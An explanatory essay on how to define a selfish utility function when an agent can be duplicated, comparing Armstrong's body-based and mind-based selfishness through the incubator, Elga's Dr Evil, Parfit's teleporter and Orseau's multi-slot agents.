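# Selfish utility functions tied to the agent's own body, and their alternatives when copies exist

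## Why "selfish" needs a fuller definition once there are copies

In decision theory, a selfish agent has preferences only about its own welfare. This definition assumes that "its own" refers to exactly one individual. Philosophers of personal identity have long imagined cases that break this assumption. In one, a machine scans a traveller and builds two of her. In another, a drug erases a day's memories, so the person who wakes on Tuesday cannot tell herself apart from the person who woke on Monday. An agent in such a case may want only what is good for itself and still have no settled preferences, because "itself" fits two people equally well.

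Writers on the problem have given roughly four answers. The agent can care about the body it occupies, about whoever has its mind, or about the people it might be, given what it knows. It can also drop "I" from its preferences and rank whole worlds. These answers lead to different bets on the same coin toss, and only some of them set copies against each other. Writers disagree about which of them should be called "selfish".

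### What a utility function has to rank

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To choose under uncertainty, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability given an act, adds the results to get that act's expected utility, and takes the act with the highest expected utility. Treating outcomes as possible worlds, meaning complete ways for things to go, is useful because almost any detail might matter to some agent.

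Most of those worlds never come about, but the agent has to rank them anyway. Someone who insures a house compares a world with a fire to a world without one, and will live in only one of them. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) makes this a formal requirement. It models the agent as a decision algorithm that does not know which universe it is in, and represents each candidate universe as a program, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Preferences about the actual universe alone would therefore not be enough. The agent's utility function instead takes the whole list of execution histories, ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, one for each program.

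A selfish agent can often ignore the worlds that do not contain it. Suppose it assigns every such world the same utility C. If none of its acts changes its chance of existing, C adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so it does not affect the choice. But C matters if an act does change that chance. An agent that exists with probability p, and has welfare u if it exists, has an expected utility of pu + (1 − p)C. Raising p by d changes this total by d(u − C), which is a gain if u is greater than C and a loss if u is less than C. In *All of lackofcheese's Comments + Replies*, the forum commenter lackofcheese raised this case with Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher whose proposal started much of the discussion, and Armstrong agreed that the value of C matters in general.

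### Everyday selfishness covers only some worlds

In 2014 Armstrong described what an ordinary selfish person seems to want, using himself as the example. He expects his later selves to form one unbroken line, each differing only a little from the one before. He values the happiness of every self on that line but does not value future copies of other people.

This statement of selfishness is incomplete because it ranks only worlds in which Armstrong exists and is never duplicated. Suppose that a machine duplicates Armstrong tonight, and tomorrow one of the two resulting men receives £100. The statement doesn't determine whether tonight's Armstrong should be pleased, or whether he should care which man gets the money. Nor does it cover a world whose only inhabitant is an exact double of Armstrong, with Armstrong himself never born. He therefore called it a partial description of a class of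 utility functions. Similarly, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = |x| agree on every positive number but differ on negative ones, so someone who had met only positive numbers couldn't say which of the two they had been using.

Limiting the agent's concern to the person it is at this instant doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that even a selfish agent must value a sufficiently close future version of itself. Otherwise it could hardly count as making decisions, since the effects of any decision fall on somebody later. Selfishness therefore already involves a relation between a person at one time and a person at another, but it is unclear how far that relation extends. In Armstrong's example, it isn't obvious that a woman on Monday would give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three, if she will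 remember nothing of Monday by then. Armstrong considers ordinary intuition a poor guide here because our evolutionary history included no duplication and no amnesia of this kind.

One can fill the gap, as lackofcheese put it, by going through the possible worlds, labeling each individual in them "me" or "not me", and deriving the utility of each world from the labels. But people disagree about where the labels go and what to do when a world contains several candidates for "me".

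### "My country" and other indexical preferences

Exact copies can come into conflict even though they seem to want the same things. Armstrong illustrates this with two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country, right or wrong". They share this belief as long as it is stated with "my", but replacing "my country" with each country's name gives two different beliefs, which may well lead them to war with each other.

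A preference of this sort, stated with "I", "here" or "now", is an indexical preference. Two selfish copies are in the same position as the nationalists. Each wants everything for "me" and would take a pound from the other for itself, so they disagree about which state of the world is better even though they think identically. An agent that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible avoids this problem. Its preference is identity-free because swapping two identical individuals doesn't change the number of paperclips, and therefore doesn't change the agent's ranking.

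Beliefs have the same feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines self-locating beliefs as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac called Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens could read a full biography of himself and a full description of the library and still not be able to say "I am Lingens, and this is the Stanford library".

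David Lewis proposed a way to represent what Lingens lacks. The older account treats the content of a belief as a set of possible worlds, or ways the universe might be. Lewis instead used centred worlds, which Ninan (2013), in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, describes as ways an individual might be. A centred world is usually defined as a world together with a marked individual, often at a marked time. Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, argues that the version commonly credited to Lewis has problems and is not his, but the rough idea is enough here.

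An identity-free utility function ranks worlds, while an indexical one ranks centred worlds, which are worlds with one individual marked. For example, a world with two identical people, one of whom holds a winning ticket, corresponds to two centred worlds, and a selfish agent prefers the one whose marked individual has the ticket. Centred worlds let us express such preferences, but they do not complete the partial definition of "selfish". The agent still has to decide which marked individuals count as itself, and how to rank a world where none of them clearly does.

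### The incubator and the coupon

Most of the argument about selfish copies uses one simple case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine, the incubator, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look the same from the inside, and nobody learns how the coin fell or how many people there are.

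The incubator case is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and a drug erases her memory of the first awakening before the second. The incubator version has no earlier self who could have made plans or promises for the people in the rooms. This makes it the harder test for selfishness, because two people created a minute ago have no shared past to make them loyal to each other.

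What should someone in one of the rooms believe about the coin? There are two standard rules, and they disagree.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the person keeps the ordinary probability of each world, then reasons as if randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in that world. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the 1/2 for tails is split equally between the two rooms, giving 1/4 each. This is the halfer position. The assumption requires a "reference class", the set of observers who count as relevant, and the choice of class can change the answer. Here the class is the people the incubator creates.

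Under the self-indication assumption, the person reasons as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who might exist, given what they know. There are three such observers, one after heads and two after tails. The person is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability of heads is 1/3, which is called the thirder position.

Both answers match a frequency. In a thousand runs of the incubator, about 500 coins land heads and produce 500 people, while about 500 land tails and produce 1,000. Half of the runs are heads runs, but only a third of the people live in one. The rules also give different answers once someone learns that they are in Room 1. Under the self-indication assumption, they should then think heads and tails equally likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should give heads 2/3, because learning the room number rules out half of the tails probability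 and none of the heads probability.

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by letting everyone the incubator creates buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. The agent has to name the highest price it would pay. Each extra pound is worth the same to the buyer as the last. An unconscious machine sells the coupons, so a very altruistic buyer need not worry about the seller's losses.

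The probability rule alone doesn't settle the price, because the two people in the tails world will act alike and a buyer has to decide how to account for that. Armstrong notes that an agent using one probability rule with one decision theory can generally behave just like an agent using the other rule with a different decision theory, so an observer who saw only their purchases could not tell what either believed. For this reason, "thirder" and "halfer" can also describe an agent that bets as if heads had a probability of 1/3 or 1/2, whatever it believes about the coin.

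### Causal, updateless and linked decisions

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects and treats other agents' choices as fixed. The buyer in Room 1 does not influence the buyer in Room 2, so a causal agent ignores the second purchase when it considers the first.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in the 2009 post, tells the agent to choose a policy: a complete rule for what to do on each thing it might observe. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's starting beliefs, before any observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets this out in symbols. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

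EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is how likely that history is if the agent follows f. It finds the best mapping, f\*, and on receiving input X it simply returns f\*(X). Evidence selects the line of the policy that applies. It never makes the agent stop caring about the worlds that the evidence has ruled out.

The two theories differ on counterfactual mugging, one of Wei Dai's own examples. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. A causal agent keeps its money because paying now brings it nothing. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked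 early enough. The updateless agent pays because, judged from the start, a policy of paying is worth half of 10,000 minus half of 100, or 4,950 dollars, while refusing is worth nothing. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of updateless decision theory and ask when agents that use them keep their properties over time.

If two programs always return the same output for the same input, an agent that determines one program's output also determines the other's, even though no signal passes between them. Armstrong defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. The two people in the tails world have linked decisions because either both buy the coupon or neither does. Even if they decide at random, they will choose the same probability of buying.

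Some linkings are also self-confirming. If both copies believe that they will decide alike, they reason from that belief in the same way and so do decide alike. They also reason in the same way if both believe that they will decide oppositely, so they reach the same decision and their belief turns out false. Armstrong's theory, anthropic decision theory, is a form of updateless decision theory for such cases. Its agents accept a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximise expected utility using only the coin's ordinary probabilities.

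A linking determines which combinations of purchases can happen, but how much the second purchase is worth to the first buyer depends on that buyer's values. If the buyer is selfish, the everyday definition of "selfish" leaves this worth open. The gap is clear in updateless decision theory, where the utility function is defined over histories of whole worlds. When a history contains two copies with the same input, nothing in the theory marks one of them as "me". Wei Dai (2011) returned to the subject two years later in *Where do selfish values come from?* and reached no settled view, except that "selfishness may offer just as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism".

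### The exchange of 2014

Armstrong had argued that selfish agents who use updateless decision theory bet as halfers. In 2014 two other contributors to the forum LessWrong, Beluga and lackofcheese, argued that they bet as thirders. Armstrong thought the new argument was sound, but found he could still build a respectable argument for his old answer. The two arguments differed only in how the agent values the heads world in which the one person created is its exact double and the agent itself does not exist. An agent bets as a thirder if it is indifferent to that world, and as a halfer if it values the double as it would value itself. Armstrong concluded that the arguments used different utility functions, both of which agree with ordinary selfishness wherever it applies.

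That dealt with worlds where the agent is missing. In reply, lackofcheese asked how much a world is worth to a selfish agent if it contains several individuals who could each be called "me". One could add up their welfare or average it, and lackofcheese thought that either might reasonably count as selfish.

Armstrong proposed a third option, which he called the simplest extension of classical selfishness. In this version, the utility function assigns its preferences to the physical being in which it happens to reside. An agent built this way has preferences even before it works out which copy it is. He cautioned that normal intuitions break down in these situations, so any choice is "somewhat arbitrary".

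## Tying utility to the body the agent occupies

Armstrong's third option is easier to examine as a formula. Take one particular body, b. For any possible world w, the agent's utility is

U_b(w) = the welfare of b in w, if b exists in w;

U_b(w) = C, a constant, if b does not exist in w.

A physically selfish agent values only the welfare of the body it occupies, so it is indifferent between all worlds that lack that body. Armstrong gives the example of two otherwise identical women, whom he labels Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she does not care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White, even though Snow White thinks and feels exactly as she would have.

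"The welfare of b" covers b's whole life, so the formula settles at least one question that ordinary intuition left open. The woman who wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with her memory wiped in between, has the same body on both days. If she is physically selfish, she should give up one chocolate on Monday to get three on Tuesday, regardless of the lost memory, because her body ends up two chocolates better off. Armstrong also considers a harsher kind of selfishness, in which she doesn't value any stretch of her life that she cannot remember. That attitude needs a different formula, because the one above treats people as separate only when they have separate bodies, as in the incubator.

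Physical selfishness also assumes that it makes sense to ask whether a body in one world is the same body as one in another. If the incubator's coin lands heads, it makes only one body. Is that body b, or the other of the two it would have made after tails? If we name the two women "Sleeping Beauty" and "Snow White", we can stipulate which of them is made after heads. But if they differ only in name, the names may not mark a real difference. An agent that values minds doesn't need this distinction.

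### How "my" finds its referent

An agent can have this utility function without being able to describe b. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai worried about how people come to care about themselves in particular. One way to build a selfish agent is to write a detailed description of it into its utility function, but no human brain contains such a description at birth.

In the discussion under the post, a commenter replied that an agent can point at itself without describing itself, and compared this to a file offset. A file offset is a number that gives the position of some data in a computer's files. The number contains no information about the data, so it is useful only while it stays on the right machine. It would pick out different data if it were copied to a computer with different files, but would still pick out the same data if the whole computer were moved to another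 building.

On Armstrong's proposal, "my welfare" refers to the welfare of the body the agent occupies, whatever the agent believes about itself. If a man wakes up in hospital convinced that he is Napoleon, his selfish preferences are still about the body in the bed. If that body has a toothache, he has a selfish reason to want a dentist, and his mistake about who he is doesn't transfer his concern to Napoleon.

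Another commenter in the same discussion used ducks to separate what someone cares about from what they believe. A person can care how many ducks live on the pond near his childhood home without being able to see the pond. He wants there to be many ducks, and a drug that made him believe there were would not satisfy that want. If he finds out that he miscounted, he corrects his estimate and still wants the same thing. Similarly, a physically selfish agent can be wrong or ignorant about which body is its own, which affects its estimates but not what it values.

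The agent's location does matter, however. One commenter asked about an agent carried in the backpack of the person it cares about. Such an agent could look after its owner very well, but Wei Dai wanted to explain the narrower case of concern for an individual who happens to be oneself. Armstrong's wording has the same restriction, because it refers to the physical being where the utility function resides. If we gave the backpack agent a preference of this kind, it would refer to the agent rather than its owner.

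### The pronoun form and the referent form

Armstrong distinguishes two ways to state an indexical preference. The pronoun form keeps the word "my" or "me", as in "everything to me!", while the referent form replaces the pronoun with whatever it stands for. The two nationalists agree only when their preferences are stated in the pronoun form.

We can treat the pronoun form as a rule, F, that takes a body and returns a utility function, so that F(b) = U_b. The tails world has two bodies, b1 and b2, named after their rooms. Both people have the rule F, and neither could find a difference between their preferences by introspection. But F(b1) ranks a world where b1 has £10 and b2 has nothing above the world where the money is the other way round, and F(b2) has the reverse ranking. A machine that duplicates an agent can reproduce F perfectly, but selfish copies still conflict because their different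 bodies are different inputs to F.

Ranking worlds by U_b is not enough to make someone selfish. Imagine a nurse so devoted to one patient, whose body is b, that she ranks worlds by U_b and gives her own welfare no weight. If the patient is physically selfish, the two rank all possible worlds the same way, but only the patient is selfish. They differ in the rule they follow, since applying F to the nurse would give the nurse's own welfare. Guillot and O'Brien (2022) defend a related view of ordinary self-concern against a sceptical challenge from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. They argue that such concern comes from relating to a human being *as me*, and that relating to this particular human being is not enough. If they are right, the pronoun form of the selfish preference is the basic one, and U_b is only what it amounts to for one person.

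### Having a preference and knowing how to serve it

Armstrong's main argument for the proposal was that it lets an agent have preferences before working out where it is. This is true of F, which the agent has from its first moment, and of U_b in the sense that there is already a fact about which body F applies to. But the agent may still need to know its location to act well.

Suppose the incubator's coin has landed tails, and both people know this. Each room has a button, and a second fair toss decides which of the two buttons works. Pressing it gives 10 units of welfare to the person in Room 1 and takes 3 from the person in Room 2. One of the two learns that her button works, but she doesn't know which room she is in. If she thinks the rooms equally likely, pressing is worth

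0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5,

so she should press. Now suppose that she first sees a "2" on the door. Pressing is then worth −3, and she should leave the button alone. Her preference hasn't changed. She wanted the best for her own body before she saw the door, and wants it afterwards, but now she knows which body that is.

The figure of 3.5 is an average over two utility functions, only one of which is the agent's. Someone who could see both rooms would calculate that pressing is worth 10 to b1 and −3 to b2, and would never arrive at 3.5, because pressing isn't worth that to either of them. The agent is like a patient who wants the right blood transfusion but doesn't know her own blood type.

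If she could check the door before deciding, she would press in Room 1 and refrain in Room 2, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Checking is therefore worth up to 1.5 units to her.

If the button gave 10 to one person and 3 to the other, she should press it without needing to know where she was. Her location matters when an act would help one of the bodies she might have and harm another, because the decision then depends on the odds of being in each. If she is in Room 1 with probability p, pressing is worth 10p − 3(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 3/13, or about 23%. The even odds were an assumption, and if she has no good way to set p, even definite preferences won't settle whether she should press.

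### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a villain with this problem. From an impregnable battlestation on the moon, Dr Evil plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He then receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences always match Dr Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup acts to deactivate the station and surrender within the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

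Elga gives Dr Evil two ways to reason. In one, he knows that he is Dr Evil, knows that the station is safe, and doesn't care what happens to any duplicate, so he carries on. In the other, he notices that Dr Evil and Dup both share his current mental state, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and holds out, he will be tortured, and his plans aren't worth that risk. Elga thinks only the second way is correct, and that Dr Evil ought to surrender.

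A physically selfish Dr Evil doesn't care about duplicates, so the first line of reasoning describes his values accurately. Its only mistake is the belief "I am Dr Evil". The threat works even though he doesn't care about Dup, because the body he cares about, his own, may be in the replica.

Dr Evil could object that he remembers being Dr Evil and that people should trust their memories. Elga answers with a simpler case. O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car overnight and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but this is no evidence that the time is 1:00, since he would remember none at 2:00 either. In the same way, Dr Evil can trust his memories as a record of what Dr Evil did, but he cannot conclude from them that he was the one who did it.

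Elga defends an indifference principle, on which two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Dr Evil should therefore think he is as likely to be Dup as to be Dr Evil. The principle doesn't apply across different possible worlds, so it gives nobody a reason to put even odds on being a lone brain in a vat.

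The argument for the principle uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. On waking, he may be Al or the duplicate, and the coin may show heads or tails, which gives four possibilities. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. His probability for heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
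3. It should also be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By the second and third claims, "heads and Al" has a tenth of the combined probability when paired with either tails possibility. The two tails possibilities must then be equally likely, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". The chance that Al is Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

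The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it by changing the story so that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails, leaving the other in a coma. Elga argues that whoever wakes has neither gained nor lost information about the coin, so he should still give heads 10%. But suppose that Al would have been 90% sure of being Al if both had woken. Then "heads and Al" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and "tails and duplicate" has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because these are equal, he should give heads 50% when he learns that one of them is true. The third claim therefore holds only for someone who already splits his confidence evenly. A reader can find it plausible in its own right, but it won't persuade anyone who starts with different odds.

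Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, attacks the same step by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Whether an American city will suffer a nuclear attack this century is uncertain, because nobody has good reason to give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks that a person's ignorance of who he is is like the nuclear case. Someone who wakes in the coma story learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. The coin toss was a matter of risk, but because he is uncertain whether he is Al, the toss may become uncertain too.

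This view preserves the symmetry between Al and his duplicate. Weatherson represents uncertainty with a range of probabilities, and treating the two hypotheses alike requires only that they have the same range. That range could be 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

A wide enough range of probabilities can leave it undetermined what a selfish agent should do. In the button case, if the woman's probability of being in Room 1 runs from 0.4 to 0.6, pressing is worth between 2.2 and 4.8, so she should press. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, pressing is worth between −0.4 and 7.4, and her beliefs and preferences together no longer determine whether pressing is good for her. Dr Evil might likewise have no definite answer about whether to surrender. Weatherson accepts this kind of result and holds that ignorance of our own identity should not give us sharp guidance.

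The indifference principle also causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. Weatherson imagines that Dr Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbered them all. If Morgan gives every number equal credence, each must get probability zero. The zeros add up to zero, yet she is certain to have some number. She therefore has to give up countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability that one of a countable list of exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists, notably Bruno de Finetti, would give it up willingly. Weatherson considers the case a strong reason to doubt the indifference principle, but not a refutation.

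A second case needs no actual infinity. Dr Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on six. On any other number, he will let Odysseus go for the moment, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and tell them the same story. One further roll decides for both duplicates, and so on until a six comes up. Based on the die, Odysseus has a 1 in 6 chance of torture. But if the process stops in the first round, Dr Evil tortures one Odysseus out of one; in the second, two out of three; and in the third, four out of seven. The share is always more than half. A physically selfish Odysseus wants to know only how likely his own body is to suffer, and Weatherson shows that reasoning with the indifference principle can lead him to two incompatible answers.

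Elga is uneasy about the principle for a different reason. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own and each set to be tortured if it surrenders. With 98 such brains, plus Dr Evil and Dup, anyone reading the message should be 98% confident of being one of the brains, and should refuse to surrender. The Force could then build thousands of brains set to be tortured if they don't surrender, and Dr Evil could respond with millions of his own. Elga is uncomfortable with the Earth's fate depending on such a "brain race". If Dr Evil is physically selfish, it is also odd that what he should do depends on the number of these brains, since none of them has any value to him unless he turns out to be one.

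### Worlds in which the body never exists

The constant C applies only to worlds where b never exists. If b lives for forty years and then dies, b exists in that world, so its utility is the welfare from those forty years. A physically selfish agent can therefore fear death in the ordinary way, whatever the value of C.

C also makes no difference when the choice doesn't affect whether b exists. For example, the agent will pay up to 2/3 for the incubator's coupon whatever C is.

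Suppose instead that a machine predicts how b would behave and uses the prediction to decide whether to build b. If b would press a blue button, the chance that b exists rises by 0.1, and b's life would be worth 5. By the formula in the previous section, a policy of pressing changes expected utility by 0.1 × (5 − C). This is a gain of 0.5 if C is 0, a loss of 0.5 if C is 10, and no change if C is 5. C is therefore the welfare level at which the agent is indifferent between existing and not existing. Adding 7 to every welfare level and to C would leave every choice the same, so "C is 0" has no meaning until we say what a welfare of 0 is like.

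This kind of case arises for an updateless agent. A causal agent that is already in b can't make it more likely that b came to exist, so it can ignore C when deciding whether to press. Physical selfishness does not determine what C should be. Two agents could both care only about their own bodies and still disagree about the blue button, because one thinks existing at welfare 5 is better than not existing and the other doesn't.

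Armstrong also questions whether a person can sensibly reason from a standpoint where she might never exist. Under John Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose as if they didn't know which person they would turn out to be. Armstrong thinks it is unclear whether the veil can extend to not knowing whether one exists at all. The woman in the incubator knows she exists because she is thinking, and she has to set that knowledge aside to count heads worlds that contain only Snow White.

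### The case for the bodily version

The proposal's most distinctive advantage is that it doesn't require the agent to have a description of itself. An infant, an amnesiac and a man with false beliefs about his past can all have selfish preferences in exactly the same sense as a well-informed adult. Natural selection could also plausibly produce such preferences, because a creature that puts effort into keeping its own body alive tends to outlast one that spreads the effort over random strangers, and it can do this without representing which creature it is.

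The formula also agrees with ordinary selfishness when each person has one body and nobody makes copies. In that case, a person's future selves on Armstrong's unbroken line are the later stages of that person's body, so caring about those selves is the same as caring about the body. A physically selfish person would therefore behave like any other selfish person until the first duplicating machine arrived. The formula would already determine which of the two resulting people she cared about, provided that one of them still had her original body.

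Finally, the proposal corresponds to a view in the philosophy of personal identity that Armstrong calls brute-physical, citing Eric Olson (1997). On this view, a person stays the same person through physical continuity. Their memories and character may change completely without creating anyone new, and a perfect psychological match in another body is someone else. If this view is right, caring only about oneself means caring only about one physically continuous being. A selfish agent will then not value the other copy in the tails world, will be indifferent to a heads world that it isn't in, and will have a selfish reason to refuse a teleporter that destroys its body and builds a replacement elsewhere.

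How much support this gives depends on whether facts about identity should determine what a selfish agent values. Someone could accept that she is her body and still care more about the survival of her memories. Armstrong doesn't rest his definition on Olson's view. He uses theories of identity to introduce physical and psychological selfishness, but defines both by the agent's preferences alone to avoid the dispute about identity. He thinks we should start from what an agent cares about and work out from that a useful notion of who the agent is, which may differ between agents.

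## Valuing the mind instead of the body

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty is indifferent to a world that contains only Snow White, her exact double. Many people would find this strange, since Snow White has the same memories, habits and hopes. Armstrong also describes a psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty, who does care about such a world. She values only herself if both women exist, but if just one of them exists, she values that one, whichever it is.

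We can write this as an extension of the bodily formula:

V_b(w) = the welfare of b in w, if b exists in w;

V_b(w) = the welfare of whoever in w has the mind identical or closest to b's, if b does not exist in w but such a person does;

V_b(w) = C, if w contains neither.

In the incubator case, the two kinds of selfish agent disagree only about the world in which Snow White is created alone. If Snow White pays £x for the coupon, which is worthless after heads, a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty values the outcome at 0 and a psychologically selfish one values it at −x. As a result, the physically selfish agent would pay up to £2/3 for the coupon, while the psychologically selfish agent would pay only up to £1/2.

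The word "psychological" is slightly misleading. After tails, the two women have identical minds, so Sleeping Beauty's body has to determine which one she values. The definition therefore goes by the body and uses the mind only as a substitute when the body is missing. An agent that went purely by psychological resemblance would value both women equally after tails, which would make it copy-altruistic.

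### The case for caring about a double

Armstrong's best argument, from 2014, is an analogy with friendship. If someone told you that the man you know is a perfect copy of your friend, and that the original never existed, you would probably still treat him as your friend. By the same reasoning, it is natural to think that a world containing only a perfect copy of you should matter to you as much as a world containing only you.

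This argument may prove too much. If your friend and his perfect copy both came to dinner, you would have no obvious reason to care about only one of them, because both would remember the friendship. Caring about both is closer to copy-altruism than to Armstrong's definition. Friendship may also be a poor guide to self-concern. We know our friends by what they are like, so anyone exactly like a friend fits our idea of him. But the man who thinks he is Napoleon still has selfish preferences about his own body, even though Napoleon fits his idea of himself much better.

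The psychological version also avoids the doubt about whether "Sleeping Beauty" and "Snow White" name two different possible people if the coin lands heads. A psychologically selfish agent gives the same utility to "I am in Room 1" and "my double is in Room 1 and I was never made", so she doesn't have to decide whether these are different cases.

Armstrong also compares his idea to Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, in which a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and nobody else continues you more closely. Nozick illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whose members scattered under the Nazis. A few members who kept meeting in Istanbul could consider themselves the Circle until they learned that a larger group had continued in America. The larger group would have the better claim, even though nothing in Istanbul had changed.

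The comparison with Nozick supports only part of Armstrong's definition. A continuer comes after the thing it continues and develops from it. Snow White doesn't continue Sleeping Beauty in the heads world, because Sleeping Beauty never existed in that world. To value Snow White, the agent has to care about resemblance between people in different possible worlds, and someone could accept Nozick's theory without caring about that.

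An old puzzle about memory is easier to resolve in a theory of value than in a theory of identity. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. She becomes a lawyer who remembers the fine, and then an old woman who remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If memory makes people identical, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman isn't the student, which is a contradiction. As Armstrong noted, concern can follow this pattern without contradiction, since the student may value all three stages of her life while the old woman values only the last two.

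### Which candidate is closest?

In their 2014 exchange, lackofcheese asked what happens if nobody closely resembles the agent. Choosing the closest person doesn't answer this, because even in a world of strangers someone is the most like the agent. The formula needs a threshold of resemblance below which a person doesn't count. At that threshold, a tiny change of character would switch the utility of a world from someone's welfare to C.

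Ties between candidates are a worse problem. Suppose that b was never made but two perfect doubles of b were, each with a welfare of 5. Adding their welfare gives the world a utility of 10, and averaging it gives 5. If tied candidates cancel each other out, as on Nozick's theory, the utility is C. Armstrong's two women don't raise this problem, because after tails Sleeping Beauty's own body breaks the tie. His definition fully covers the incubator but would fail for a slightly larger one.

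The remaining objection, from lackofcheese, was that if you care about people like you in worlds where you don't exist, you would surely also care about them in worlds where you do. Armstrong answered that he was describing a set of values, not claiming that anyone should have them. He also tried to make those values look familiar with an example. If your future self joined a silly religion, you would probably still think of that person as you and help them, perhaps grudgingly. But if you had been duplicated and the other duplicate lived in a way you approved of, you might decide that the other duplicate was your true self and give it all your help. After this, lackofcheese conceded that the closest-continuer approach made some intuitive sense, but still disagreed with it.

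The example also shows an awkward consequence of caring only about the closest candidate. Suppose the religious successor has a life worth 5, where 0 is a life barely worth living. If this is your only successor, your utility is 5. If the more congenial duplicate also exists, with a life worth 2, your utility falls to 2, although nobody is worse off and one more person has a life worth living. You therefore have a selfish reason to prevent the duplication. If the duplicate's life would instead be worth 20, you have a selfish reason to want the duplication, and once the duplicate exists you won't care whether the religious successor is miserable.

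### Stepping into a teleporter

In Derek Parfit's best-known example, a machine on Earth scans a traveller and destroys her body. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica out of new matter. Armstrong thought a psychologically selfish agent would cheerfully step into the scanner, while a physically selfish one might not.

No reward on Mars can compensate a physically selfish traveller for the loss of her body, because a different body would enjoy it. The replica is clearly not "the same physical being", since it shares neither matter nor an unbroken physical history with her. The case would be less clear if the machine shipped her own atoms to Mars and reassembled them. We normally say that a watch survives when a repairer takes it apart and reassembles it, but the bodily formula doesn't specify whether a person does.

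The formula for psychological selfishness has to be changed before it fits Armstrong's traveller, who is happy to teleport. Her body, b, exists in the world where she teleports, since it lived there until the scan. Taken literally, the formula's first line therefore applies, and she places no value on the replica. To get the intended result, we have to apply the rule at each moment, so that she values b while b is alive and whoever is closest to b otherwise.

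But suppose the machine builds the replica first and destroys the original an hour later. During that hour only the original counts. The traveller does not care whether her replica spends the hour in agony, apart from any lasting effects, even though she will value the replica as herself as soon as the original dies. We could instead decide that whoever ends up as her successor counted all along. Then which of the two she should care about now would depend on which of them dies later.

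In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) formalises both kinds of teleporter as decision problems. The travellers are idealised AI agents with unlimited computing power, and each occupies a numbered "slot", which we can think of as a computer or a robot body. At every step, an agent acts, the environment may copy it into other slots or delete it, and each surviving agent receives a reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. Agents remember their past actions and observations but are not told which slot they are in.

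In the companion paper, *The Multi-slot Framework*, Orseau finds no single obvious way to say which future rewards belong to an agent that can be copied. He concentrates on two families of agent. A "contentist" identifies with its information and averages the rewards of all its copies. A "locationist" identifies with a slot, either one fixed in advance or the one it believes it now occupies. A locationist that identifies with its present slot is close to Armstrong's physically selfish agent, with hardware in place of a body. The contentist differs from Armstrong's psychologically selfish agent because it cares about all its copies even while the original survives.

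Orseau's cut-and-paste machine can move an agent to another slot without leaving a copy behind. The agent gets reward R if it moves and R′ if it stays. The contentist moves whenever R is greater than R′. The locationist stays whenever R′ is above zero, however large R is, because it gives no value to rewards in other slots.

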